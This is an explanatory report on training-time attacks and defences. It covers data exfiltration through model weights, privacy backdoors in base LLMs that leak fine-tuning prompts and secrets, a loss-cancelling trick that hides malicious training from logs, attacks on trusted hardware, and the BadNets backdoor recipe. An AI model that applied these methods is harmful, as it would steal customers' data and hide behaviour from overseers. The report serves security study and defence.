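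Medical data platforms are an obvious target, because some let researchers train on patients' scans and take away only the model. *High-Capacity Robust Medical Image Exfiltration via Neural Network Weight Replacement* (Thellier, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by a dishonest researcher on such a platform, but a supplier of training code could use the same method. A separate network compresses each image into 512 numbers that resemble the random values that training normally starts with. The attacker uses these numbers as the model's starting weights, then trains the model as usual. Training changes the numbers, but usually not enough to ruin the image they encode.

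A 30-megabyte model could hold 99 brain MRI scans of 153 slices each. When it held a smaller load of 1,641 images, its score for outlining brain tumours fell from 77.0 to 73.9 out of 100. The recovered images scored 83.2 for similarity to the originals, where 100 means identical, but recovered liver scans scored only 53.2. Thellier and colleagues did not test whether anyone could identify a patient or make a diagnosis from the recovered images, and some of the detail may come from the decompressing network rather than the original scans. The results are strong evidence of how much data a model can hold and how durable that data is, but weaker evidence of how much medical information gets out.

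### Base models that capture a later customer's data

A supplier may not even need to provide the training code. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, altered only the weights of a base model, so that fine-tuning would write some of the customer's examples into it. Their "data trap" is a neuron with output

h = max(0, w·x + b)

where x is the input and w·x is its weighted sum. The attacker chooses w and b so that very few examples make h positive. As long as h is zero, training leaves w and b alone. When an example x̂ does switch the neuron on, one training step changes them to

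w′ = w − ηg·x̂ and b′ = b − ηg

where η is the step size and g measures how quickly the loss rises with h. The change in w is the training example multiplied by −ηg, and the change in b is −ηg alone. The attacker knows the original values, so dividing one change by the other gives x̂.

This works only if later examples don't overwrite the captured one. After the step, the sum inside the neuron for a new input x is

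(w·x + b) − ηg(x̂·x + 1)

If inputs contain no negative numbers, the last bracket is always positive. A large positive g then keeps the sum below zero for every later input, so the neuron stays off for the rest of training. Feng and Tramèr made g large by connecting the neuron to the output through a very large weight, which makes the network's prediction on the captured example in effect random. The trap fails if that prediction happens to be correct, which has about a one in a thousand chance of happening in a task with a thousand categories.

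Feng and Tramèr recovered dozens of fine-tuning examples from image and text models, including near-perfect sentences. But the traps reduced the models' accuracy, and the attack assumed the customer would adjust all the weights, so it did not cover LoRA. In most of the experiments, the attacker also needed the fine-tuned weights. Using only queries, they recovered an image from a small network in fewer than 10,000 attempts.

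*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the attack for language models that needs only the ability to send requests to the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning examples usually pair a prompt with a good answer, and the attack recovers the prompts. Before release, the supplier trains the base model to follow a secret instruction to repeat, word for word, a training prompt that begins with a given word, and to refuse if no prompt begins with that word. The supplier mixes this with normal training, and in the experiments the model's general performance did not drop.

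A customer then fine-tunes the model on private examples and puts it online. The supplier sends the secret instruction with common opening words such as "What" or "Write" and collects the replies. These are now the customer's prompts, although the supplier trained the model on its own prompts. According to Zhang and colleagues, the instruction makes the model imitate the user's side of the conversation, and fine-tuning has changed what the model predicts users will write.

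They tested four Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion weights, each fine-tuned on 5,000 examples. Knowing nothing about the private dataset, they recovered up to 76.3% of its prompts word for word. The share rose to 94.9% for the largest model when they knew every opening word and how many prompts began with it. That took 200 attempts per prompt, or a million in all. In a smaller test, the backdoor raised the share recovered from 9.1% to 39.6%, so ordinary memorisation accounts for only part of the leak. The supplier also gets some invented prompts and can't always tell them from the real ones.

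This method is poor at finding passwords and access keys, which are random strings that may appear only once. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) targeted them through the program code that comes with many open-weight models. Nearly half of the 60 top text-generation models they surveyed on Hugging Face require the customer to run such code. The malicious version searches for patterns such as "key" followed by an equals sign, numbers each secret it finds, and trains the model to return a secret when someone asks for its number. A check code in the reply shows whether the secret is real or invented.

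The code also keeps this extra training out of the customer's logs. It adds the extra loss, then subtracts a copy of it that the software treats as a constant. The two terms cancel in the reported loss, but only the first affects the gradients, so the weights still change. With LoRA, Li and colleagues recovered more than 98% of the targeted secrets exactly. Cursor's stray credentials show that real training data can contain such secrets even after cleaning.

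People who contribute training data can mount a similar attack. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), an attacker who supplied about 2% of the fine-tuning examples extracted more of the other contributors' prompts than Zhang and colleagues' backdoor did. So even a customer that trusts its base model has to consider who wrote its training examples.

### A hidden leak in a "private" training service

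Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the result of training can depend on any one record. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single record, and let M be a training method that involves some randomness. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ E) + δ

When ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, adding or removing your record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. When ε is 8, it can make a result nearly 3,000 times more likely, so the guarantee is very weak. DP-SGD, the usual way to train a network under this limit, caps each example's influence on every training step and adds random noise.

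Engineers who train with differential privacy often accept a large ε because they expect real attackers to learn much less than the privacy bound allows. Feng and Tramèr showed that this is unsafe when the base model is untrusted. They prepared a base model so that one chosen example would have the largest permitted effect on certain weights. An attacker who could only query the final model then learned nearly as much as the bound allows about whether that example was in the training set.

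A provider can also advertise differential privacy and not deliver it. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) proved that testing a service from outside cannot rule this out. In the paper's construction, the service checks part of each input for a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the signature is valid, the service returns the training dataset. Otherwise it answers with the properly trained private model. A training service can also secretly check the datasets that customers upload for a signature, and switch to a non-private training method when it finds one.

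An auditor without the key would have to forge a signature to see anything unusual, so even a very large number of test queries would not help. The service is still not differentially private, because its answer to a signed input reveals every record.

The provider in this example already holds the data, so it gains nothing new. But it can give the key to anyone, which endangers the people in the dataset, who were told that users of the model could not learn about them. Bell and colleagues proved that such a service is possible but did not report finding one. Their proof covers only audits that query the service, and someone who could read the code it actually runs might well find the signature check.

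### What the defences cost

The easiest defence is to round the weights or replace their low-order bits with random noise. Song and colleagues point out that this barely reduces accuracy because the model hardly depends on those bits, which is also why data can be hidden in them. But it doesn't change the weights' signs, which can also carry data, and Thellier and colleagues could still recover their scans, with some loss of quality, after 4-bit quantisation.

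Further fine-tuning does more damage to both the hidden data and the model. In Thellier and colleagues' tests, it lowered the legitimate tumour model's score from 77.0 to 75.8 and the hidden scans' similarity score from 83.2 to 68.2. They suggest reordering the neurons instead. Reordering a layer's neurons doesn't affect accuracy if the next layer's weights are reordered to match, but it scrambles data that the attacker reads in a fixed sequence. They have not tested this, and an attacker might be able to store markers that restore the order.

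Inspecting the weights for unusual statistics can reveal some encodings. Song and colleagues found that correlated weights had a visibly abnormal distribution, but weights trained on synthetic labels looked normal. The customer also needs to know what the weights of an honestly trained model look like, which may require another training run.

Reading the training code takes expert time and is not very reliable. In Kim and colleagues' study, 93.3% of participants missed the malicious part. Customers could refuse to run code that comes with a model, but they would lose access to nearly half of the popular models in Li and colleagues' survey. Comparing a downloaded model's hash with one its publisher has released takes very little effort. *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), a separate paper with the same main title as Feng and Tramèr's, recommends this check for detecting altered copies of public models,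 but it doesn't help if the original publisher is the attacker.

Zhang and colleagues' attack depends on a setting that customers control. Several popular fine-tuning tools train the model to predict the prompts as well as the answers, which makes it memorise the prompts. Training only on the answers should therefore remove much of the memorisation the attack needs, probably with little downside. Searching for the secret instruction is less promising, because the model leaks little without it. When Zhang and colleagues used a nonsense phrase as the trigger, that phrase recovered 35.9% of the prompts, while a plain request for training data recovered 6.2%, close to the 4.6% from an honest model. Training for longer made the leak worse. Limiting requests per user would slow the theft but somewhat inconvenience heavy users.

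DP-SGD stopped the attack almost completely, but the model lost most of its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on 5,000 mathematics problems. Without protection, the extracted text matched real prompts for 50.9% of its length on average. With DP-SGD, the match was at most 1.3%, even at an ε of 100. Accuracy on the mathematics test fell from 14.0% to between 1.2% and 4.6%, and training took about one and a half times as much time and memory. The dataset was small and the task was hard, and the noise DP-SGD adds generally does less damage with larger datasets.

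The customer must also be able to trust the code that adds the noise. Bell and colleagues designed a private training method that lets a provider prove cryptographically that it is private, without revealing the data or the model. Checking the proof took three hours on a laptop, compared with about 100 hours for an earlier method. However, the model was a logistic regression, which is far simpler than a neural network.

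## Training on data the provider cannot read

Encrypting a dataset in storage doesn't hide it from the provider once ordinary training begins. Researchers have four main ways to keep the data hidden during training. A trusted execution environment decrypts the data only inside a protected part of the provider's hardware. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) splits every number between servers so that no single server can read it. Homomorphic encryption lets the provider compute on numbers that stay encrypted. Federated and split training keep the raw data with the customer, who sends out only intermediate results.

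| Method | What the provider sees | What the customer has to trust | Cost in published tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution environment | Encrypted memory and traffic | The chip makers, and that nobody has tampered with the server | 10 to 13% on one eight-GPU server |
| MPC | Random-looking shares of each number | That the parties holding the shares never pool them | 2.5 hours to fine-tune on 32 short texts |
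| Homomorphic encryption | Encrypted numbers only | The mathematics of the encryption | 11 minutes for 16 examples on a two-layer model |
| Federated or split training | Weight updates or intermediate results | That these don't give the data away | The customer does some or all of the training |

### One training job inside trusted hardware

Suppose a hospital wants to fine-tune an open-weight model on patient records, using a rented server with an Intel processor and eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes the protections on such a machine.

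The provider first starts a confidential virtual machine. Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor (the program that divides a server among customers) never holds. The GPUs then start in their own confidential mode, which encrypts the data they exchange with the processor and with each other.

The next step is attestation. The processor hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The GPUs also supply signed reports. The hospital checks the signatures and compares the hash with that of the program it expects. If the signatures are valid and the hashes match, the hospital opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine and sends the decryption key for its dataset. The program decrypts the records there, trains the model and encrypts the finished weights for the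 hospital before they leave the virtual machine.

The hospital can use the hash to check which program is running, but not what the program does. If the provider wrote the program and it copies patient records to another server, the attestation will still be valid. The hospital therefore has to supply the code or inspect it, and code that hides records in the weights can be hard to spot.

### Which chips can do this, and what it costs

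Before GPUs had a confidential mode, researchers looked for ways to train on them without exposing the data. *DarKnight*, a system described in *Privacy and Integrity Preserving Training Using Trusted Hardware* (2021), kept images inside SGX, an older Intel trusted execution environment, and sent only encoded versions to three ordinary GPUs. It trained one image classifier more than eight times as fast as SGX could alone.

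Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU to offer a confidential mode on a large scale. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other GPUs, so a job on several H100s has to send traffic between them through the host processor to keep it secret. The later Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, encrypts both the memory and the links. In September 2025, Microsoft and Google offered H100s in confidential mode, but no cloud company yet offered Blackwell chips that way.

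Asad and Grunseid timed training on eight B200 GPUs with the protection on and off. Turning it on lengthened a training step for a model with 41 billion weights by 13%, from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds. The slowdown was 11% for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each input, and 24% for the 41-billion-weight model when it was trained with 8-bit numbers. Nearly all of the extra time went on encrypted traffic between GPUs, while the arithmetic ran at full speed. At 11 to 13%, a 48-hour run would take five or six hours longer, which is a small delay for a hospital that couldn't otherwise use the cloud. Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, and they assumed that the hardware was secure.

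They tested only one server, and larger jobs are harder. GPUs in different servers normally exchange data directly, but confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to pass through both host processors. Their figures don't measure the overhead this adds. Jin and colleagues consider it impractical to train today's largest models in trusted hardware, because the work has to be spread over many machines and not every accelerator supports it. A forthcoming hardware standard, TDISP, would let GPUs and network cards exchange protected data directly.

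### Attacks by whoever holds the server

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, an attack on the trusted hardware in Intel's and AMD's servers. They placed a device between the processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. The encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, so the researchers could use the repetitions to extract secret keys. The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025).

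Some of the extracted keys sign attestation reports. Anyone with one of these keys can run a customer's job on an unprotected machine and still produce a report that passes every check. The researchers also used this to defeat the protections of Nvidia's confidential GPUs without breaking the GPUs themselves.

AMD responded in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation, because SEV-SNP isn't meant to stop physical attacks. SC Media reported that Intel planned none either. That position is defensible if the customer fears other tenants or remote hackers, but it is much less reassuring if the customer fears the provider, which owns the server and can open the case.

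A newer device makes physical attacks harder to notice. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a small board that drops some writes to memory. The processor later reads the old contents, which still decrypt properly, and cannot detect that they are out of date. The board works at the memory's full speed and takes minutes to install. On Intel's TDX, the researchers used it to switch a confidential virtual machine into debug mode and to forge attestation reports.

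Two other attacks on AMD machines need no added hardware, so AMD can't dismiss them as physical attacks. In *Mior* (2026), a malicious hypervisor diverts the security processor's memory traffic to a device it controls while the server starts up. This prevents essential protections from being set, and the hypervisor can then read and alter the customer's memory or forge the customer's attestation. *SKYFALL* lets privileged software recover data left in the processor's cache.

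Attestation can also fail when the chips work as designed. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can divert an attested connection to a compromised machine, as reported in SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The customer verifies a genuine server but encrypts its data for a different one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

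Trusted hardware is still worth having because it stops a curious engineer who has a login but no physical access to the data centre from reading the data. It would probably also have left intruders like those at Fireworks with only ciphertext, provided that customers released their keys only to attested machines. It makes reading the data harder for a determined provider, but by less than the chip makers' descriptions suggest.

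### Splitting numbers between two servers

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) hides the data without depending on a chip maker. The customer splits each number into two random-looking shares and gives one to each of two servers. The servers train on the shares by exchanging messages, and neither sees the original data.

In this example, a customer wants to hide the number 123, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 1,000. The customer picks a random number, 871, as the first share. The second share is 123 − 871 = −748, which becomes 252 after adding 1,000. Server A gets 871 and server B gets 252. The two shares add up to 1,123, which has a remainder of 123. The share 871 alone gives server A no information about the secret, because it was equally likely to be picked for any secret from 0 to 999.

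Now the customer shares a second number, 45, as 310 and 735. The servers can add the two secrets without talking to each other:

| | Server A | Server B | Both shares added |
|---|---|---|---|
| First secret | 871 | 252 | 1,123 → 123 |
| Second secret | 310 | 735 | 1,045 → 45 |
| Sum | 1,181 → 181 | 987 | 1,168 → 168 |

Multiplication takes more work. To multiply secrets x and y, the servers need shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product c = ab, prepared in advance. They reveal d = x − a and e = y − b to each other, which is safe because a and b are random and used only once. Since x = a + d and y = b + e,

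xy = c + d·b + e·a + d·e

Each server can now compute its share of xy from numbers it already has. But each such multiplication requires a round of messages, comparing two numbers requires several, and a neural network uses a huge number of both operations.

Secret sharing keeps the data private only if the servers don't collude. If their operators pool the shares, they can recover the whole dataset by adding them together, and the customer has no way of finding out. Two servers at one cloud company therefore give little protection, and a cautious customer would hire two companies with no reason to cooperate. Most protocols also assume that the operators are "semi-honest", meaning they follow the instructions but study whatever they see.

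### How large a model MPC can train

Mohassel and Zhang's *SecureML* (2017) was an early system for training on data split into shares held by two servers. It mainly trained linear models and small neural networks. Later progress came partly from GPUs. *CryptGPU* (2021) cut the estimated time to train AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, from over a year to just over a week. *Wildest Dreams* (2024) reports that a later system, Piranha, trained an image classifier with more than 100 million weights in under a day and a half.

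As of late 2026, the largest model trained entirely this way appears to be RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019 with about 355 million weights. *SecP-Tuning* (2025) fine-tuned all of the model's weights on shares. With inputs of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), one training step took 652 seconds and required 970 gigabytes of communication. A full run on much shorter texts took 66 hours.

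*VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reduced that to 2.5 hours on a fast local network by training only a LoRA adapter in the model's last eight layers. Accuracy on a test of film-review sentiment was 86.4%, against 86.7% for ordinary training. But the training set contained just 32 short texts, and each party had to exchange 3.9 terabytes. The same run would take about 28 hours on a simulated long-distance connection, which is more realistic if the parties are separate companies.

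Neither group reports how long the same step takes without protection, but a rough estimate is possible. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so a batch of 32 texts averaging 17 tokens needs around 1.2 trillion operations. The A100 GPUs that Xie and colleagues used can do more than 100 trillion a second. Even if other delays stretched an ordinary step to a tenth of a second, their protected step of about 60 seconds would still be about 600 times slower.

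Part of the difficulty comes from how MPC represents fractions, as whole numbers with a fixed number of binary digits after the point. Multiplying two of them doubles the number of digits after the point. In a shortcut that goes back to *SecureML*, each server drops the surplus digits from its own share. The servers don't have to exchange messages to do this, but the result is occasionally very wrong. Xie and colleagues' protocol therefore discards any training step with an implausibly large gradient, without either party learning which steps were discarded. It discarded about 10% of steps on the film reviews and half on longer texts. When they left the bad steps in, accuracy on one task fell from 65.7% to 52.7%, close to what guessing would achieve.

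*VeilTune*'s division of roles also limits its appeal to customers. The two parties are the data owner and the provider, so the owner must have its own GPU server and stay connected throughout. A third party must supply the prepared random numbers and not collude with either of them. At the end, the provider receives the adapter, which may have memorised some of the training examples.

### Calculating on encrypted data

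Homomorphic encryption removes the need for a second server. The customer encrypts its data, keeps the only key and sends the ciphertext to one provider. The encryption has the unusual property that calculations on ciphertexts carry over to the numbers inside them. Writing Enc(x) for the encrypted form of x,

Enc(x) + Enc(y) = Enc(x + y) and Enc(x) × Enc(y) = Enc(x × y)

The provider can therefore run a whole training step and end up with encrypted weight changes that it can't read.

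However, the provider can only add and multiply the encrypted values. It has to approximate functions such as the exponential with polynomials, and picking the largest of several numbers is very awkward. Each multiplication also adds noise to the ciphertext. After a certain number of them (12 in one recent design), the provider has to refresh the ciphertext through a computationally intensive procedure called bootstrapping, or the result will no longer decrypt correctly.

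That design comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FELID*. They fine-tuned a language model with two layers, compared with 24 in RoBERTa-large. One batch of 16 examples took 650 seconds on an Nvidia H200, including 407 seconds for 919 refreshes. The previous best method took 5,238 seconds on the same hardware. Encryption lowered the model's average score over three tasks only slightly, from 0.750 to 0.746. But one of those tasks has about 2,500 training examples, and five passes through them at this speed would take nearly six days, compared with minutes at most on a GPU without encryption.

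MPC is generally faster than homomorphic encryption. In *PriFT*, Ma, Makri and Zisaric (2026) used both methods to train a small network on features that a transformer (the usual design for language models) had already extracted from the data. MPC largely outperformed homomorphic encryption, and both came close to the accuracy of ordinary training. A customer who can't find two independent parties might still prefer homomorphic encryption, because its secrecy depends on a mathematical problem staying hard to solve rather than on anyone's conduct.

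Both methods are only slightly more developed for running models than for training them. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that a three-server system called PUMA ran a model with seven billion weights at about five minutes per token.

### Keeping the raw data at home

In federated training, each data owner trains a copy of the model on its own machines and sends the weight changes to a central server, which combines them. This suits a group of hospitals that want one model without pooling their records. Each owner needs its own hardware, so the method does little for a customer that hired a provider because it had no GPUs.

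Split training moves more of the work to the provider. The customer runs the first few layers on its own machine and sends their outputs to the provider, which runs the remaining layers and sends gradients back.

The raw data never leaves in either case, but what does leave can reveal it. Feng and Tramèr's data traps recovered an example by dividing the change in a neuron's weights by the change in its bias, and the same division can work when nobody has altered the model. Suppose that an update comes from a single image with pixel values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, and that the image switches on a first-layer neuron for which g, the rate at which the loss rises with the neuron's output, is 0.4. The neuron's gradients are then

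weights: 0.08, 0.36, 0.20 and bias: 0.40

Dividing the first three numbers by the last returns the pixels exactly.

Larger batches help, because the server then sees a weighted blend of the images that activated the neuron. But a neuron that responds to only one image in the batch still reveals that image. Split training has a similar weakness. If the first layers come from a public model, the provider can search for inputs that produce the outputs it received from those layers.

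Researchers often add cryptography to close these gaps. *PriFFT* (2025) describes federated fine-tuning on secret shares, so that the server never sees an individual update. In *HE-OFT* (2026), each participant trains an adapter without encryption on its own machine, then encrypts its single contribution and sends it. The paper's reason for this arrangement is that training under encryption is impractical at that scale.

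Providers also have reason to be wary of split training, because it can expose their models to customers. Xie and colleagues studied a design in which the customer sees intermediate results computed with the provider's private adapter. From the results for 32 examples, a customer could build a copy that agreed with the adapter on 99.2% of test inputs. A company that sells access to a closed model is unlikely to accept that risk.

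### Hidden data and a dishonest model

A provider that can't read the data may still be able to corrupt the training. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) shows how one cheating server can do this. In most protocols that assume semi-honest servers, a server can change the result of any multiplication from xy to xy + ε, choosing the error ε without knowing x or y.

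A cheating server can corrupt training with small errors in the right places. Many neurons output max(0, x), which depends on a comparison whose result is a single bit. If the server flips that bit, the neuron outputs min(0, x) instead. By combining such changes, the server can shift, enlarge or erase the gradients for chosen steps. In simulations, Jagielski and colleagues used this to poison models and to make them leak training examples, with essentially no risk of detection. A company's concern for its reputation offers little protection if it wouldn't be caught.

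Some protocols withstand cheating servers, but they need even more computation and communication than protocols that assume servers follow instructions, which already need a great deal. The homomorphic system in *FELID* likewise assumes that the provider follows instructions. Its encryption stops the provider from reading the customer's examples, but does not ensure that the provider trains on all of them and nothing else.

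Trusted hardware does better on this point, because sound attestation shows that the provider is running the program the customer chose. It can also be used to audit a run afterwards. But the program starts from a base model that somebody else trained, and keeping the customer's data secret does not remove any backdoor already in that model.

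## BadNets: a backdoor inserted by the training provider

Encryption and trusted hardware mainly protect the customer's data, whereas *BadNets* is about the finished model. In 2017 Gu and colleagues trained what they called BadNets, neural networks that pass a customer's accuracy test and misbehave only when the input contains a signal the attacker has chosen. Their short workshop version cites one concurrent paper on neural-network backdoors, but *BadNets* set out the problem of the dishonest provider in the form that later researchers took up. At the time, Dolan-Gavitt said that "no one is thinking about this issue", as quoted in NYU's *Even Artificial Neural Networks Can Have Exploitable 'Backdoors'*.

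### The customer's test and the attacker's aims

The customer chooses the architecture and sends the provider a description of it, along with the training data. The provider returns a set of weights, Θ′, which the customer accepts only if

accuracy of F(x; Θ′) on the validation set ≥ a*

The threshold a* might come from the customer's knowledge of the task, from a simpler model that it trained itself, or from the contract.

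The provider never sees the customer's validation set, but a malicious provider can still get a good estimate of the backdoored network's score on it. The validation examples usually come from the same source as the training examples, so the provider can set aside some of the training data and test the network on that.

Besides reaching a*, the attacker wants the network to give a different answer whenever the trigger is present. Let P(x) be 1 if the input x contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. Let Θadv be the attacker's weights, Θ* the weights that honest training would have produced, and l(x) the answer the attacker wants. Then, for every x with P(x) = 1,

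arg max F(x; Θadv) = l(x) ≠ arg max F(x; Θ*)

where arg max picks the category to which the network assigns the highest probability. In a targeted attack, the attacker specifies the answer, such as "speed limit" for any stop sign with a certain sticker. In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer will do.

The formula requires success on every triggered input, which real networks don't quite achieve. Researchers therefore report clean accuracy, which is the network's accuracy on ordinary inputs, and the attack success rate, which is the percentage of triggered inputs on which the network gives the attacker's answer.

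The customer specifies the network's architecture and would notice extra layers. This rules out the easiest backdoor design, which adds a second network to detect the trigger and a final layer to override the normal answer when the trigger is found. The attacker instead has to fit the normal task and the trigger detector into the same neurons, using only the choice of weights. The attacker is otherwise unrestricted, and can add training examples, change the settings of the learning algorithm or write some of the weights by hand.

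### What counts as a backdoor

The formula alone doesn't distinguish a backdoor from an accidental bug. Any two honestly trained networks disagree on some inputs. If P(x) is 1 for exactly those inputs and l(x) is the output of one of the networks, the formula holds even though nobody planted anything. With a backdoor, somebody chose the trigger, trained the network to respond to it, and can produce triggered inputs at will. Intent is therefore part of the definition, and it is hard to establish from the weights because a planted flaw and an accidental one may look the same.

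An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that an honestly trained network misreads it. Researchers had already found stickers that made ordinary networks misread stop signs, but they had to search for patterns that worked on the particular network. A provider that controls the training can instead pick any sticker, including one that nobody would find suspicious, and teach the network to respond to it. Gu and colleagues report that every sticker pattern they tried worked.

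Better training might remove adversarial examples, because they exploit a network's errors. A backdoor uses the network's ordinary ability to recognise some property of an input and respond to it. Gu and colleagues therefore expected backdoors to remain a threat even if somebody solved the problem of adversarial examples.

Data poisoning can insert a backdoor, but it often has a different aim. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, classify ordinary poisoning as an attack on availability, because it makes the whole model worse, and a backdoor as an attack on integrity, because the model keeps working but gives some false answers. *BadNets* describes an example of ordinary poisoning from earlier research on collaborative training, in which an attacker who poisoned 10% of the data could make the model misclassify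 one category 99% of the time. However, the model then failed on ordinary examples of that category, so a validation set would expose the attack.

Ownership watermarks are a good test of the definition because they use the same technique to protect a model from theft. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018) watermarks networks by backdooring them. The owner assigns arbitrary labels to a small secret set of images and trains the model to reproduce them. If a suspicious copy turns up, the owner sends it the images and compares its answers with the assigned labels. With 100 images randomly labeled from ten categories, an unrelated model would match about ten labels by chance, while a stolen copy should match nearly all of them. *Have You Stolen My Model?* (2018) describes this as a good use of backdoors.

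A watermark of this kind is hidden, deliberate and active only on a secret signal, so it is a backdoor by any definition that doesn't mention harm. That classification seems right, because a customer who finds odd behaviour in a delivered model can't tell from the weights whether it is there to prove ownership or to let someone cheat. In practice, a customer has no reason to worry about a watermark it added itself, but a provider that adds one without telling the customer has delivered a model with undisclosed behaviour. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also suggests that a pattern known only to the trainer could establish ownership.

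### How to train a BadNet

Gu and colleagues began with MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 images for training. Their network had to identify the digit, from 0 to 9, in each image. It had two convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights (filters) across the image, followed by two ordinary layers. When trained without a backdoor, it misclassified 0.50% of images.

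BadNets used two triggers: a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, and a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. It first checked that this corner was dark in all the original images, so that no ordinary digit would set off the backdoor.

The attacker chooses a fraction p of the training set. With p = 0.1, the procedure is as follows:

1. Pick 6,000 of the 60,000 images at random and copy them.
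2. Stamp the trigger on each copy.
3. Give each copy the label that the attacker wants, so that a stamped 7 might carry the label 8.
4. Add the copies to the original 60,000 images, which keep their correct labels.
5. Train the customer's architecture on all 66,000 images.

Write x̃ for a stamped copy of x. Training now tries to minimise

the sum of L(F(x; Θ), z) over the 60,000 originals + the sum of L(F(x̃; Θ), l(x)) over the 6,000 copies

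The loss is low only if the network classifies digits normally when the corner is dark and gives the attacker's answer when it is bright. A network that ignored the corner would get almost all the copies wrong, and they make up one in eleven training examples, while a network that always followed the copies' labels would fail on the originals. Ordinary training finds weights that meet both conditions, although in some cases Gu and colleagues had to adjust the step size or the number of examples per step.

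Adrian Colyer called this "relatively unsurprising" in an October 2017 blog review of the paper. Networks usually have more capacity than their tasks need, and the trigger is a very reliable feature to learn because the bright pixel is always in the same place, while handwriting varies from one image to the next.

The added images stay on the provider's machines. The customer receives weights in the architecture it asked for, with no extra layers, and the file is the same size as it would be without the backdoor. Each pass through the training data takes about 10% longer, which a customer would be unlikely to notice on the bill.

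### Results on handwritten digits

BadNets tests two kinds of attack. In a single-target attack, the trigger makes the network read one digit as another, such as a 1 as a 5. The paper tests all 90 possible pairs with the single-pixel trigger. In the all-to-all attack, the trigger makes the network read each digit as the next one up, so 3 becomes 4 and 9 presumably becomes 0.

| Network | Error on clean images | Error on triggered images |
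|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained | 0.50% | not applicable |
| Single-target attacks | 0.45% to 0.67% | at most 0.09% |
| All-to-all attack | 0.48% | 0.56% |

In the right-hand column, an answer is wrong if it differs from the one the attacker wanted, so a low figure means a successful attack. The least successful single-target attack, which tried to make the network read a 1 as a 5, failed on about one triggered image in 1,100.

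Clean error was never more than 0.17 percentage points above the honest network's, and for some pairs it was slightly below. If the customer had set a* at 99%, all 91 of these networks would have passed. A customer that demanded the honest network's 99.5% would have rejected some of them, but might also have rejected honest work, since two honest training runs rarely give exactly the same accuracy. The all-to-all network's improvement of 0.02 percentage points on clean images amounts to two of MNIST's 10,000 test images, too few to show that the backdoor helped.

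The all-to-all result is more impressive because the network still has to recognise the digit to give the intended wrong answer, such as 4 for a 3 or 8 for a 7. Its error on triggered images is therefore close to its error on clean ones, and the few failures may largely be digits that were hard to classify even without the trigger.

Gu and colleagues compared training sets in which 10%, 33% and 50% of the images were poisoned. As the share rose, the backdoor failed less often on images with the trigger, but the network made slightly more errors on clean images. The backdoor already worked at 10%, so an attacker had little reason to poison more.

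BadNets also reports that some first-layer filters in the all-to-all networks appeared to detect only the trigger. The trained network had therefore learned something like the separate detector that the attacker wasn't allowed to add, but within the customer's own architecture.

MNIST is an easy task with clean, centred images, and misreading a digit in an experiment does no harm. These results show that the method works on MNIST, but it may not work on photographs of real objects.

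### Traffic signs and the Post-it note

The next experiments used a US dataset of 8,612 images taken from cars, with boxes marking the position of each traffic sign. The network, Faster R-CNN, finds regions of a picture that might contain a sign and then classifies them. Gu and colleagues trained it to distinguish stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs.

The researchers tested three triggers: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. Each was about the size of a Post-it note and sat at the bottom of the sign. They pasted the trigger into training images digitally and scaled it in proportion to the sign, but they couldn't tilt it to match signs seen at an angle because the dataset didn't record the angle.

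In the targeted attack, the trigger was meant to turn a stop sign into a speed-limit sign. All figures below are percentages.

| | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered stop signs read as speed limits | not reported | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |
| Clean accuracy, all signs | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Clean accuracy, stop signs | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
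| Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Clean accuracy, warning signs | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |

The attack worked more than 90% of the time with every trigger. Clean accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points with the yellow square, 2.9 points with the bomb, and not at all with the flower. *BadNets* claims that clean accuracy drops by less than 1%, giving the yellow Post-it note as an example, but the drop with the bomb was larger. A customer that had set a* at 88% would have rejected the bomb network and accepted the other two.

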